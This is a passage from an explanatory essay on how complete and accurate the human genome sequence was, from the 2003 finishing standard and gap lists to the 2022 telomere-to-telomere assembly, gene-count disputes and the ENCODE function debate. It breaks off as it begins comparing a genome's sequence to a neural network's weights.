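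The check had several limitations, most of which Schmutz and colleagues acknowledged. They had sampled clones from particular production periods, and warned that clones from early and late in the project probably contained more errors. The seven centres had produced only 55% of the genome. For another 39%, the Stanford group and its partners exchanged data with the Sanger Institute in Britain, but neither side did any new sequencing, and the centre that had submitted a clone verified the suspected errors in it. Nobody sampled the remaining 6%, which came from many smaller contributors. The Stanford group was also part of the project, having produced some of its sequence.

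This method could not detect some errors. The team compared each sequence with the clone rather than the donor's DNA, so if the bacteria had altered a fragment while copying it, an accurate reading of the altered fragment would count as correct. They also counted an error only if the centre's original data supported the correct sequence.

The consortium could detect some of these copying errors by comparing overlapping clones, which share a stretch of DNA that bacteria had copied separately in each. If both clones come from the same copy of a donor's chromosome, any difference in that stretch must be an error. If they come from different copies, it may instead be a real difference between the chromosomes. The consortium examined overlaps between 4,356 clones from the same libraries, totalling about 174 million bases, and expected half of the overlaps to involve the same copy.

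The results fell into two clear groups. One had about one single-letter mismatch per 100,000 bases, as expected from errors, and the other had about one per 1,000, as expected from inherited differences. The consortium then counted missing and extra letters in the pairs without single-letter mismatches. It halved the number of disagreements, because the error could be in either clone, and estimated 0.55 errors of this kind per 100,000 bases. This test covered five times as much sequence as the Stanford one and used a different method, so the similar results are good evidence that the sequence was well within the standard.

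### Was anything missing or in the wrong place?

A sequence can have nearly every letter right and still have whole pieces missing or in the wrong order. To test for this, the consortium made a new set of clones called fosmids, which each hold about 40,000 bases of human DNA because of how they are packaged. It sequenced both ends of about 750,000 fosmids and looked for those ends in the finished sequence. If the sequence was correct, each fosmid's two ends should lie about 40,000 bases apart.

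For 86% of the fosmids, each end matched a unique place, and in 99% of these cases the distance between the ends was within 7,500 bases of the expected value. The consortium was particularly interested in the junctions where it had joined one clone's sequence to the next. About 97% of these junctions had at least one correctly spaced fosmid spanning them. Many of the rest were in repetitive areas, where a fosmid end could match several places.

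The same data could reveal missing pieces. If 5,000 bases are absent from the sequence, the ends of a fosmid that spans the spot will appear about 35,000 bases apart instead of 40,000. The consortium found 242 suspicious regions. It compared them with the chimpanzee genome, which supported a deletion in 35% of cases, and then tested some of these in DNA from several people. About two-thirds of those tested were real differences between people, and one-third were errors. Since the method detects only about half of deletions between 3,000 and 30,000 bases, the consortium estimated that the sequence had perhaps 50 to 100 erroneous deletions, averaging 5,000 bases.

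Together, these deletions would remove 250,000 to 500,000 bases. But each deletion counts as one error, so they would add at most 100 to the roughly 28,500 errors implied by the reported rate. A genome sequence can therefore have a very low error rate and still be missing a considerable number of bases.

To estimate how much of the euchromatin was missing, the consortium searched its sequence for DNA that other researchers had already sequenced. It began with 17,458 known genes, using sequences copied from their messenger RNA. It aligned 99.74% of these over almost their full length. About 0.06% were missing entirely, and 0.23% were missing a segment. This test probably underestimated how much was missing, because the centres had made a special effort to find sequence for missing genes.

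A random sample avoids that bias. The consortium took 5,000 short fragments from a project that was cataloguing human variation and searched the finished sequence for both ends of each. After it removed heterochromatic repeats and other unsuitable material, 99.3% of the remaining end reads aligned. With a sample of this size, chance alone would usually change the figure by only about a quarter of a percentage point. The result also fits the consortium's estimate that the 308 gaps in the euchromatin contained about 28 million bases, or 1% of the total. But these fragments had also been copied in bacteria, so any sequence that bacteria cannot copy, even in short pieces, would have been missing from both the reference and the sample.

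### Did the project finish by definition?

In April 2003, *The New York Times* reported that scientists considered the human genome complete. Fourteen years later, Eric Lander, whose laboratory at the Whitehead Institute had sequenced more of the genome for the project than any other, told Sharon Begley of the news site STAT that the finished sequence was not finished, "as a matter of truth in advertising". He added, "I always say 'finished' is a term of art." Begley (2017), in *Psst, the human genome was never completely sequenced*, also quoted Craig Venter, who had led Celera's rival effort, and the Harvard geneticist George Church. Both agreed that nobody had sequenced the whole genome, and Church estimated that 4% to 9% was missing.

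The definition makes completion easier to claim because it accepts any gap that available techniques cannot close. The 95% target limited missing sequence to 5% of the euchromatin, but heterochromatin had no limit because the project did not count it.

The boundary between the two was also uncertain. The project targeted 43 chromosome arms. At the inner end of each arm, near the centromere, the sequence should run into heterochromatin, but on 13 arms the consortium saw no sign that it had. At the outer end, the sequence reached the telomere on only 21 arms. The consortium counted both kinds of shortfall as gaps, but it could not rule out further unique sequence beyond the points where its own sequence stopped.

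In the project's defence, it published a list of what it had left out, with estimated sizes. The 2004 account lists 33 heterochromatic regions totalling about 198 million bases: the 24 centromeres, the short arms of five chromosomes, three regions next to centromeres and a large block on the Y chromosome. Anyone could use these figures to work out how much of the whole genome the sequence covered. Lander recalled that the project's leaders had realised at the beginning that existing technology could not handle the repeats, and had expected the next generation of scientists to find a solution, so the project did not exclude them only when it needed to announce success.

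This defends the scientific record well, but the announcement less well. NHGRI's press release of April 2003 explained that "finished sequence" was a technical term, gave the permitted error rate and mentioned fewer than 400 remaining gaps. It reported coverage of 99% of the gene-containing regions, but gave no percentage for the whole genome. BioWorld's *Telomere to telomere the human genome is done* (2022) quotes Eric Green, NHGRI's director at the time of the article, recalling at a 2022 press conference that he had called the 2003 sequence "essentially complete (or near-complete)". The 2003 release does contain the words "essentially complete", but far below a headline that says the consortium "completes" the project.

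The list of gaps was also incomplete. Besides the suspected deletions, geneticists knew of places where the sequence looked continuous but lacked DNA that some or all people carry. On chromosome 14, they could not find certain known genes, and no listed gap remained that could contain them. The published gaps still gave a good estimate of how much sequence was missing.

The press release also played down the gaps, on the grounds that they appeared to contain very few genes. Lander told Begley that he was between agnostic and a little sceptical about whether the unread regions mattered for disease, then conceded that he might hold that view only "because we can't read them".

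The project had a practical reason to stop, even if the missing DNA was important. Its centres were organised to apply the same methods to millions of fragments, and the remaining gaps needed new methods and individual research projects. That work could be slow. Chromosome 22 had 13 gaps when it became the first human chromosome to meet the finishing standard, in 1999. By the spring of 2004, geneticists had partly filled two of them.

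## Did falling costs finish the genome, and why did the last 8% take until 2022?

Falling costs alone did not finish the human genome. The official price of sequencing one fell about 180,000-fold between September 2001 and May 2022, and the first assembly without gaps appeared in March 2022. But most of the price drop came from machines that produced short reads, which could not resolve the long repeats in the missing 8%. Geneticists closed those gaps with long reads. Cheaper sequencing still mattered, because the work took far more data than anyone could have afforded in 2001.

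### What did a finished base cost?

According to Wetterstrand and LoTempio's *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, scientists at a 1985 workshop expected a human genome project to cost about $100 million and take ten to twenty years. By 1988 the estimate had risen to $3 billion to $6 billion, or $1 to $2 per base, and the project went ahead on the $3 billion figure.

The Human Genome Project's leaders set a goal of sequencing 500 million bases a year at less than $0.25 per finished base. When NHGRI announced the project's completion, it reported that by November 2002 the sequencing centres could produce more than 1.4 billion bases a year at less than $0.09 each. It put the cost of the whole project at $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, less than the $3 billion that Congress had been led to expect.

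These figures look inconsistent because the $2.7 billion total, about 95 cents for each of the 2.85 billion bases, covers all US spending on the project. NHGRI says this included genetic maps, the genomes of other organisms, new technology and research on ethics. It estimates that the human sequence itself cost $500 million to $1 billion worldwide, or roughly 18 to 35 cents a base. Inflation also changes the total. The yearly budgets listed by the US Department of Energy for 1988 to 2003 add up to about $3.8 billion, apparently not adjusted for inflation.

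### What does the official price per genome include?

Since 2001, NHGRI has collected cost data from the sequencing centres it funds, originally to help manage those centres. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand give the full series, which ends in May 2022, in *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions*.

| Date | Cost per genome | Fall since the previous row |
|---|---:|---:|
| September 2001 | $95,263,072 | |
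| March 2003 | $53,751,684 | 1.8-fold |
| October 2007 | $7,147,571 | 7.5-fold |
| October 2008 | $342,502 | 21-fold |
| October 2015 | $1,245 | 275-fold |
| May 2022 | $525 | 2.4-fold |

If costs had halved every two years, in line with Moore's law for computer hardware, a genome would still have cost $78,229 in May 2022. Costs broke most sharply from that trend in January 2008, when the centres switched to a new generation of machines that read millions of short fragments in parallel.

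NHGRI estimates the price of a typical genome by multiplying the cost of raw sequence by the amount needed for a genome of 3 billion bases. It assumes sixfold depth for the older machines, which produce reads of 500 to 600 bases, and thirtyfold depth for the main short-read machines, which produce reads of 75 to 150 bases. The price includes labour, equipment and chemicals, but excludes assembly, quality checks and most of the analysis.

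From 2008 onwards, it also assumes that a reference genome already exists. A $525 genome is therefore a large set of short reads, which a laboratory compares with the reference to find where one person's DNA differs. The laboratory does not reconstruct the chromosomes from scratch, and it cannot place reads from a region that the reference lacks.

Finished genomes remained much more expensive than drafts. NHGRI estimated that in 2006 a good draft cost about $14 million, while a finished sequence would probably have cost at least $20–25 million. By 2015, nearly all human genome sequencing stopped at the draft stage.

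### When does closing the next gap stop being worthwhile?

To get the most useful sequence for its money, a project should keep closing gaps until the next one would cost more to close than it is worth. The first gaps are cheap to close because a new batch of random reads closes thousands of them at once. Later batches cost the same but close fewer gaps because fewer remain.

For a genome of 3 billion bases sequenced to a depth of 8 with 500-base reads, the Lander-Waterman model predicts about 16,000 gaps. Raising the depth by one means sequencing another 3 billion bases. At about half a cent per raw base, the price implied by NHGRI's figure for September 2001, that would have cost about $16 million.

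| Increase in depth | Gaps closed | Cost per gap closed |
|---|---:|---:|
| 8 to 9 | 9,400 | $1,700 |
| 9 to 10 | 3,900 | $4,000 |
| 10 to 11 | 1,600 | $9,800 |

Each step makes the next gap about 2.4 times as expensive to close. If closing a gap is worth $5,000 to the project, sequencing should stop at a depth of 10. If sequencing then becomes ten times cheaper, two or three more steps become worthwhile. Falling prices can move the stopping point as long as the gaps are due to chance.

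If a gap contains a repeat longer than the reads, however, extra depth does not close it at any price. The project was much closer to this position in 2003. NHGRI estimates that the draft cost about $300 million and that finishing it cost another $150 million. (The consortium's own estimate was higher, and put the cost of finishing at about the same as the draft.) Finishing reduced the number of gaps from 147,821 to 341, at an average of about $1,000 per gap on NHGRI's figures. At that average, closing the last 341 would have cost less than $350,000, a trivial sum for the project.

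The centres stopped because they had no method that would close the remaining gaps for close to the average price. In the 2003 announcement, NHGRI said that high-throughput sequencing had reached its "natural conclusion". The decision to stop depended on what the next gap would cost to close with the tools available, so a sufficiently different tool could change it.

### Did cheap short reads close the remaining gaps?

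The years after 2003 are a good test of whether lower prices were enough to finish the genome. By the consortium's 2004 figures, about 226 million bases were unread, counting both heterochromatin and the gaps in euchromatin. *Rare disease genomics in an era of human pangenomics* (Folland, Monahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that GRCh38, the version of the reference released in 2013, still had about 151 million unknown bases in its chromosomes. It also contained 59 million bases of simulated sequence, much of it a computer's approximation of the repeats at centromeres. In total, nobody had properly read 210 million bases.

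Between October 2004 and October 2013, NHGRI's price per genome fell about 3,600-fold, while the unread part of the genome shrank by roughly 7%. This comparison slightly understates the progress because some of the simulated sequence drew on real reads, but price still seems unlikely to have been the main obstacle.

The new reads were cheaper but shorter, which made long repeats harder to resolve. Folland and colleagues cite estimates that short reads cannot resolve 10–15% of the genome. The reference also had gaps that no amount of sequencing could close. The laboratories that maintained it had built it from several people's DNA, and the sequences on either side of these gaps came from chromosomes with different arrangements. No DNA molecule contained both sides as the reference showed them, so there was no correct sequence to put between them.

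Geneticists mostly used the savings to study more people. The International HapMap Project, described by Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand, catalogued common genetic differences in more than 250 people in the early 2000s. Sequencing all their genomes might have cost over $2.5 billion, so the researchers sequenced selected regions and tested for known differences elsewhere. By the 2020s, the public database gnomAD had data from 76,156 whole genomes. For a study of common differences in the readable 90% of the genome, adding a thousand people was usually a better use of money than trying to close the gap at one centromere.

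Still, cheaper sequencing made the eventual solution affordable. The team that completed the genome in 2022 collected two kinds of long reads, at depths of 30 and 120, and short reads at a depth of 100, mainly for checking. These reads total about 760 billion bases, which would have cost roughly $4 billion at the raw price of 2001, more than the entire Human Genome Project. Lower prices were probably necessary, but the team also needed reads that nobody could buy in 2001.

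### How did long reads resolve the repeats?

*The complete sequence of a human genome* (Nurk, Koren and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Telomere-to-Telomere Consortium combined two sequencing technologies with complementary weaknesses. Oxford Nanopore machines could produce "ultra-long" reads of more than 100,000 bases, and occasionally more than a million. These reads could span many repeats, but Taylor and colleagues put their accuracy at only about 98%, which means about 2,000 errors in a read of 100,000 bases. If two copies of a repeat differ at one base in a thousand, the errors in such a read outnumber the real differences by about 20 to one.

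Pacific Biosciences had developed a more accurate kind of read, called HiFi. Its machines read the same circular molecule several times and combine the results into a single read of about 20,000 bases, with an error rate of around 0.1%. HiFi reads are too short to span the longest repeats, but accurate enough to distinguish many repeat copies that look identical in noisier data.

The choice of DNA made those differences easier to interpret. In an ordinary person, two similar reads with different letters might come from two copies of a repeat, or from the same place on the maternal and paternal chromosomes. The team avoided most of this ambiguity by using CHM13, a cell line from a complete hydatidiform mole. This is an abnormal pregnancy in which the fertilised egg loses the mother's chromosomes and duplicates the father's. Each chromosome in CHM13 has a nearly identical partner, so reads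 that differ consistently almost certainly come from different places. The team did find a few thousand small differences between the partners, and one large deletion on chromosome 15.

Nurk and colleagues began with the HiFi reads. Most errors in these reads are miscounts in runs of a single letter, so the team shortened every run to one letter (AAAA became A). They corrected other small errors by comparing reads, then joined reads only where their overlaps matched exactly.

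The result was a graph in which each node is a stretch of sequence that the software could assemble unambiguously and each link is an overlap. A repeat that occurs in several places may appear as one node with several links in and out. To reconstruct a chromosome, the team had to find a path that visits every node the right number of times.

The earlier example of two sequences with a repeated TTAG works in the same way:

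```
CA TTAG CC TTAG GG TTAG AC
CA TTAG GG TTAG CC TTAG AC
```

In both cases TTAG would be a single node with about three times the normal depth, so the path must pass through it three times. The depth does not show whether CC or GG comes first. But if one long read runs from CA through TTAG into CC, only the first sequence fits. That read can contain quite a few errors, as long as CC is still recognisable. In such cases, the team took the order from the ultra-long reads and the exact letters from the HiFi reads.

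The team could find the correct path through most tangles by hand using read depth, without ultra-long reads. The graph for most chromosomes was close to a straight line, which suggested that different chromosomes share few perfect repeats longer than about 10,000 bases. Accurate reads of 20,000 bases could therefore resolve much of the genome. But the machines produced too few of these HiFi reads from stretches rich in G and A, so the team filled the resulting breaks with an earlier assembly of nanopore reads.

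Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025), in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, later used the same combination of reads for six ape species and assembled 215 of 290 chromosomes without gaps. They used ordinary animals, which have two different copies of each chromosome, because better software had made the copies easier to separate.

### How complete was the 2022 assembly?

The new assembly, T2T-CHM13, contained 3,054,815,472 bases in 23 gapless chromosomes, 1 to 22 and X. Nurk and colleagues estimated about one error in 10 million bases, or Q70. At that rate, the whole sequence would contain around 300 errors, compared with about 300,000 at the project's old error limit.

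The Telomere-to-Telomere Consortium tested its assembly by aligning the original reads to it and looking for disagreements. In the first draft, the consortium found and corrected four large errors and 993 small ones. It also compared the assembly with 647 separately sequenced clones from the same cell line. The assembly matched 644 of them almost perfectly, and the other three clones turned out to contain errors. Laboratory counts of repeated units agreed with the assembled lengths of the arrays tested.

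Some regions still looked suspicious, usually because they had too few HiFi reads. The team published a list of these regions, which covered 0.3% of the assembly. The equivalent figure for GRCh38 was 8%.

Although the assembly was called "gapless", it also had a weakness in the long arrays of ribosomal DNA, or rDNA, on five chromosomes. Genes in these arrays produce RNA for the cell's protein-making machinery. Each repeated unit is about 45,000 bases long, and neighbouring units can be identical. The arrays on chromosomes 14 and 22 each consist mainly of one version of the unit, so the team could assemble them by estimating the number of copies. The arrays on chromosomes 13, 15 and 21 mix several versions, and the team could not establish their order even with ultra-long reads.

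For those three arrays, Nurk and colleagues estimated the number of copies of each version and then grouped identical versions together. They knew this order was artificial and said readers should treat the arrays as "model sequences". Together the three arrays contain less than 9 million bases, or under 0.3% of the genome. Most of the project's finishing group had favoured a similar solution for unresolved repeats in 2001.

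It is also unclear how useful one exact version of these arrays would be as a reference for other people. Nurk and colleagues cite an average of 315 rDNA copies per person, with a standard deviation of 104. The number can change within one person's body, particularly with age and in some cancers. The team could still have aimed for the exact sequence in its own cell line.

### How did geneticists add the Y and the second copy?

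T2T-CHM13 had no Y chromosome because it came from a hydatidiform mole, and a mole with two copies of the Y cannot survive. In 2023 the consortium added a Y from HG002, a cell line from an Ashkenazi man. The complete set of human chromosomes therefore combined DNA from more than one person, as the Human Genome Project's reference had.

A normal human cell has 46 chromosomes, so a complete reference of 24 still omits nearly half of one person's DNA. In *A complete diploid human genome benchmark for personalized genomics*, Hansen, Dwarshuis and colleagues (2026) report assembling all 46 from one person, known as HG002. They used deeper long-read data and identified which parent each copy came from using short sequences found in only one parent. The resulting genome is about 6 billion bases long and is meant as an answer key for testing sequencing methods.

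The team called its work the Q100 Project. A score of Q100 means less than one error in 10 billion bases, so a sequence of this size would probably have none. The paper calls this goal "aspirational, yet practically unattainable". Version 1.1 reached an estimated Q68.9, or one error in about 8 million bases, which is nearly 800 errors across both copies of the genome.

The true number of errors may be much higher, because the scoring method misses some kinds. It checks whether every string of 31 letters in the assembly also occurs in accurate reads. If a mistake in one copy of a repeat matches another copy, the method misses it, because the incorrect string still occurs in the reads. An early version of the assembly scored Q63.1, which implies around 3,000 errors. The team then made 38,037 small corrections. It accepted a batch when reviewers judged more than half of a sample to be right,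 so some of the changes may have been mistakes. But even if only half were improvements, the score had missed most of the errors.

Hansen and colleagues report that 99.35% of the sequence is free of *detectable* errors. They excluded the other 38.8 million bases from the benchmark, and rDNA accounts for 86% of these. The two copies of the genome contain ten rDNA arrays. The team resolved one short array on the father's copy of chromosome 13 and left gaps in the other nine, with a total estimated length of 31.1 million bases. In the 2022 assembly, the consortium filled such regions with model sequences. The newer genome has more visible gaps partly because Hansen's team chose not to do this.

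The cells themselves may also limit how precise a genome sequence can be. HG002 is a line of immune cells, which cut and rejoin some of their DNA as they develop. This made the parental markers misleading in several immune genes, so the team had to check those regions another way. Of 73 cells examined in the laboratory, some had extra sets of chromosomes and a few appeared to have a rearrangement. Differences between cells hardly matter when the standard is one error in 10,000 bases, but to reach less than one error in an entire genome, researchers have to decide which cell's DNA they are trying to describe.

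Assemblies like these still take much more work than ordinary genome sequencing. Folland and colleagues describe a study that used long reads to assemble both copies of 65 people's genomes. It assembled only 39% of the chromosomes from telomere to telomere. NHGRI's $525 figure does not cover this kind of assembly.

### Was the missing part as large as expected?

Adding the 226 million missing bases to the 2.85 billion in the 2004 sequence gives an estimate of about 3.08 billion for the whole genome, which can be checked against the completed chromosomes.

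The 2022 sequence, T2T-CHM13, has 3.055 billion bases but no Y chromosome. Hansen and colleagues give 216.8 million bases for HG002's X and Y together. The X accounts for about 154 million, which leaves roughly 62 million for the Y. Adding the Y to T2T-CHM13 gives a measured length of 3.117 billion bases.

| | Estimated in 2004 | Measured by 2023 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Whole genome, including X and Y | 3.08 billion | 3.117 billion |
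| Amount missing from the 2004 sequence | 226 million | about 265 million |

Geneticists' estimate of the missing part was about 15% too low. Their estimate of the total was only a little over 1% too low because they had already read more than 90% of the sequence. Some of the difference may be real variation, since the measured chromosomes came from different people than the 2004 sequence, and repeat arrays vary in length.

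Most of the missing DNA lay in regions on the 2004 list, such as the centromeres and the short arms of the five chromosomes that carry rDNA. Geneticists already knew of these regions from microscopes and rough maps. When Nurk and colleagues compared their assembly with GRCh38, they found 238 million bases that were new or in a corrected arrangement. Repeats around the centromeres made up 76% of this and rDNA another 4%. The five short arms totaled 66.1 million bases.

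Another 19% consisted of other large duplications, which were harder to anticipate. Some lay in known gaps, but others were not on the list of gaps because the old reference had merged two copies or omitted one without showing a break in the sequence.

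## Did a finished sequence give a complete account of the genome?

A finished sequence gives only the order of the letters. Geneticists still have to work out which stretches are genes, when cells use them and whether most of the remaining DNA does anything. In *The status of the human gene catalogue*, Amaral, Carbonell-Sala and colleagues (2023) note that the Human Genome Project began with two central goals, to analyse the structure of human DNA and to locate all human genes. They say the 2022 assembly achieved the first, while the second has proved far more complicated than expected. Geneticists had agreed on a permitted error rate and a coverage target for the sequence, but never on a comparable standard for a finished list of genes or other working parts.

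### How many genes are there?

A protein-coding gene is a stretch of DNA that a cell uses to make a protein. The cell copies the gene into RNA, a related molecule, and then reads the RNA three letters at a time to build the protein. *CHESS* (2018), a paper on a newer gene catalogue, describes how estimates of the number of these genes fell.

| Year | Protein-coding genes | Main basis |
|---|---:|---|
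| 1990s | 50,000–100,000 | Fragments of messenger RNA |
| 2001 | 27,000–39,000 | The two draft sequences |
| 2004 | 20,000–25,000 | The finished sequence |
| 2007 | 20,500 | Comparison with other species |
| 2014 | 19,000 | Evidence from proteins |
| 2022 | 19,969 | The first gapless assembly |
| 2026 | 19,956 and 19,190 | The two copies of HG002's genome |

Better sequence explains much of the fall in the estimated number of genes between 2001 and 2004. The draft's gaps and errors split many genes into pieces, and software counted some of the pieces as separate genes. The public consortium had allowed for too little of this double counting. It had assumed that its catalogue listed each predicted gene 1.4 times on average, and each gene already known from other research only once. The finished sequence showed that the averages were 1.7 and 1.3. Correcting these two numbers alone lowers the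 consortium's 2001 estimate from about 31,000 genes to about 24,000.

The last 8% of the genome made little difference to the count of protein-coding genes. Nurk and colleagues predicted 19,969 in the 2022 assembly, only 79 more than in the older reference, GRCh38, excluding the Y chromosome from both counts. They found 140 coding genes without a counterpart in GRCh38, but identified them by their close resemblance to known genes, which does not prove that they produce proteins. Maquedano, Cerdán-Vélez and Tress (2025), in *The state of the human coding gene catalogues*, report supporting evidence for only two new coding genes in the assembly. Most of the 140 belong to large families of recently duplicated genes, and Maquedano and colleagues expect no more than a handful to be real additions.

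For the HG002 genome, Hansen and colleagues counted 19,956 coding genes on the mother's chromosomes and 19,190 on the father's. Most of the difference arises because the mother's set includes an X chromosome and the father's includes a Y, which has far fewer genes. On the other 22 chromosomes, they found 13 genes only in the mother's copy and 12 only in the father's. The mother's total is very close to the 2022 figure, but it confirms that figure only weakly, because Hansen's team mostly located the earlier reference's genes in the new genome and copied their labels. Any mistaken labels would have carried over.

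The team also checked about 37,000 of these genes, counting both copies, and classed 250 as "broken". Most of a broken gene may still be present, but it has a faulty start or end, a premature stop signal, or a sequence that would produce a very different protein. Someone who knows every letter of HG002's genome still has to decide whether to count these as genes.

### Why does the count still move?

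Two gene catalogues can differ even when their curators work from the same sequence, because curators must decide what counts as a gene and how much evidence to require.

Maquedano and colleagues compared the three main catalogues, Ensembl/GENCODE, RefSeq and UniProtKB. Each lists between 19,950 and 20,485 coding genes. The merged list has 21,871, but only 19,268 of these appear in all three. Curators disagree about the other 2,603, or almost one in eight.

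Some of these disagreements are about definitions. The largest group is 669 "readthrough" genes, which are catalogued because cells sometimes copy two neighbouring genes into one RNA. Another 429 are segments of antibody and T-cell receptor genes, which immune cells cut and join to make working genes. RefSeq classes these segments as "other" instead of coding, which accounts for much of the fall in its total since 2018 and involved no correction to the sequence.

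Other disagreements are about evidence, particularly for pseudogenes, which are defective copies of genes. For example, all three catalogues list *HIGD2B* as a coding gene. A cell could still translate its sequence from start to finish, and cells in the testis copy it into RNA. But large protein surveys have not detected its protein in any tissue, including the testis, and the gene is clearly defective in orangutans and many monkeys. Researchers first identified it as a pseudogene in 2007. Maquedano and colleagues agree, and think the human version has not yet acquired a mutation that visibly breaks it.

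Researchers can show that a sequence codes for a protein by finding the protein, but they cannot show that a sequence never does, as Maquedano and colleagues point out. A protein might appear only in a cell type or at a stage of development that nobody has tested.

Agreement between catalogues is therefore a poor measure of their error rate. The agreed set includes *HIGD2B* and at least 274 other genes that Maquedano and colleagues flag as potentially non-coding. Adding the 2,603 disputed genes gives 2,878 possible mistakes. If curators removed them all, about 19,000 genes would remain. Some removals would probably be wrong, since the same group has also found supposed pseudogenes that produce proteins.

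The catalogues are nevertheless converging. The number of disputed genes, excluding readthrough genes and immune segments, fell by about a third between the group's 2018 and 2025 analyses. Amaral and colleagues think the count of protein-coding genes could settle within a few years.

Amaral and colleagues are much less hopeful about non-coding genes, whose RNA functions in the cell without serving as a template for protein. In late 2022, catalogues listed between 17,623 and 96,411 genes for long non-coding RNAs, which have at least 200 letters. They would call a sequence a non-coding gene only if its RNA has a discernible function, but most catalogues also include RNAs with no known function. Cells make many long non-coding RNAs in small amounts, so these could be useless by-products. Researchers also have no validated way to predict such an RNA's function from its sequence.

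More data could make genes harder to count. By convention, curators treat overlapping RNAs as products of a single gene. As researchers sequence more RNA, they find more RNAs that extend into the next gene. Amaral and colleagues warn that the convention could eventually merge almost every gene on a chromosome into one "super gene", which would be useless as a category.

### Is 80% of the genome functional, or less than 10%?

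The parts of genes that code for protein make up only about 1% of the genome. In 2003 NHGRI launched the Encyclopedia of DNA Elements (ENCODE), a project to find all the functional parts, including those outside genes. Dahl (2004), in *Genomics*, described it as picking up where the Human Genome Project left off. The researchers tested their methods on 1% of the genome until 2007, according to *A User's Guide to the Encyclopedia of DNA Elements (ENCODE)*, and then extended the work to the rest.

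The ENCODE consortium mapped where cells copy DNA into RNA, where regulatory proteins attach, and how cells package and chemically mark their DNA. In 2012 it announced that it could assign biochemical functions to 80% of the genome. A region qualified if it showed at least one of these kinds of activity.

Graur, Zheng and colleagues (2013), in *On the Immortality of Television Sets*, objected that purifying selection conserves less than 10% of the genome. Purifying selection removes harmful mutations because the individuals who carry them have fewer descendants. It is detectable because DNA under this pressure changes more slowly than other DNA as species diverge. If 80% of the genome is functional and selection maintains less than 10%, then at least 70% of the genome must keep its functions indefinitely without selection. Graur and colleagues considered that absurd, because random mutations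 should eventually destroy any function that selection does not protect.

The two sides were using "function" in different senses. *An Evolutionary Classification of Genomic Function* separates what a piece of DNA does from why it exists. For example, a protein may attach to a stretch of DNA by chance, with no effect on the organism. ENCODE's experiments could detect the attachment but could not, by themselves, show that it mattered to the organism.

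| What counts as functional | Share of the genome | Approximate number of bases |
|---|---:|---:|
| DNA that codes for protein | about 1% | 34 million |
| DNA under purifying selection | 3–15% | 90–470 million |
| DNA with any activity that ENCODE counted in 2012 | 80% | 2.5 billion |

*Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* gives the middle range. The highest and lowest figures differ about seventyfold, though everyone was studying essentially the same sequence, and better sequencing could not have settled which definition to use.

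Mattick and Dinger (2013), in *The extent of functionality in the human genome*, defended the view that much of the genome is functional by questioning how researchers measure conservation. Conserved DNA changes more slowly than it would without selection, so researchers need a baseline rate for DNA that isn't under selection. They often estimate it from old repeats, the remains of sequences that once copied themselves around the genome, and assume that these repeats have no function. If some of them do, the baseline is too slow and researchers will miss other functional DNA. Mattick and Dinger also argued that regulatory DNA can change more freely than protein-coding DNA and still work.

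These objections make an exact figure doubtful, but they probably do not close the gap. Studies that allow for fast-changing functional DNA tend to give estimates nearer 15% than 3%. Researchers have also used a different baseline, positions within genes where changing the letter does not alter the protein. *Genomic indicators of gene function* (2026) cites studies in which much of the genome is indistinguishable from these neutral sites.

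Critics of the 80% figure accept that some non-coding DNA is functional. *The Case for Junk DNA* lists many kinds with known roles, including the switches that control genes and the repeats at telomeres and centromeres. The two sides disagree about how much of the rest to presume functional without further evidence.

By 2020 ENCODE was using more cautious language. *Expanded encyclopaedias of DNA elements in the human and mouse genomes* defines functional elements as sequences that specify a molecular product, such as a protein or RNA, or have a biochemical activity with a mechanistic role in regulation. *Perspectives on ENCODE* reports nearly a million "candidate" regulatory elements in the human genome and says that they "may" have functional roles. The matter was still open in 2026. *Genomic indicators of gene function* assumes each region is junk until researchers show otherwise, and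 recommends combining biochemical and evolutionary evidence rather than relying on either alone.

### Transcribing and explaining

Genetics therefore had two tasks, to write down what the genome contains and to explain what those contents do. Only the first had an agreed endpoint, and the second remained unfinished when the first was done.

Amaral and colleagues describe a patient whose doctors missed the genetic cause of the seizures because the standard catalogue entry for the gene *CDKL5* lacked some of its exons, the segments that remain in the finished RNA. The doctors made the diagnosis after curators corrected the entry. Clinicians do not look for the cause of a disease in exons that nobody has catalogued, even when they have the patient's whole genome sequence.

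An explanation of the genome also can't be checked against fixed answers, as the sequence could, because what a piece of DNA does can depend on the cell and the moment. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome’s Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* (2026) gives the example of enhancers, stretches of DNA that help switch genes on when the right combination of proteins attaches. An enhancer may lie millions of letters from the gene it controls. It may affect several genes, and each gene may respond to many enhancers.

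To explain an enhancer, researchers therefore need to know which proteins activate it, in which cells and with what effect, as well as its position and sequence. Wendy Bickmore, a genome biologist at the University of Edinburgh, told the magazine it was "embarrassing" that 25 years after the Human Genome Project, researchers still did not know where all the enhancers were, let alone what they did. She was optimistic that researchers could understand how the genome works and thought the field was converging on a shared framework, but a framework does not specify how much they must explain before they can stop.

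### How did the finished sequence help?

The finished sequence did not explain the genome, but it made the search for explanations faster and more reliable. In 2004 the consortium looked for genes that still work in mice and rats but have recently stopped working in humans. It found 37 candidates and completed tests on 34, of which 33 were genuine. The same search on the draft had produced a much longer list, but many of the apparent mutations were sequencing errors.

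The 2022 assembly brought similar benefits. It contains 23 close relatives of *FRG1*, a gene in a region linked to a form of muscular dystrophy. GRCh38 has only nine, so reads from the missing relatives matched the wrong gene and produced false variants. Nurk and colleagues report that reanalysing data from 3,202 people with the new reference eliminated tens of thousands of false variants per person.

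A complete sequence also limits where undiscovered genes can be. Researchers can now search the 8% of the genome that was unread before 2022 and could have contained many unknown protein-coding genes. In the sequence that GRCh38 lacked, Nurk and colleagues predicted only 99 coding genes, about 0.5% of the total. For any function encoded in this genome, researchers have a finite list of positions to examine, but no comparable list of all the cells and conditions in which to test them.

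## What in a neural network would correspond to the sequence?

The closest counterpart to a genome's sequence is the full list of a network's weights. The list is finite, each weight has a fixed place in it, and anyone with the model's files can read every value exactly. Interpretability researchers therefore start with the equivalent of a complete sequence, which geneticists did not have for the human genome until 2022. But they lack an agreed unit for explaining the weights. They have tried neurons, features, circuits and components of the weights. Only neurons have a total that everyone can agree on, and most of the field has doubted that they are the right unit.

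### A text without gaps or errors

A training program writes a network's weights to a file, so researchers don't have to reconstruct them from overlapping reads. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers can also record every adjustment made during training. They think complexity, rather than opacity, is the main obstacle to a theory of these systems.

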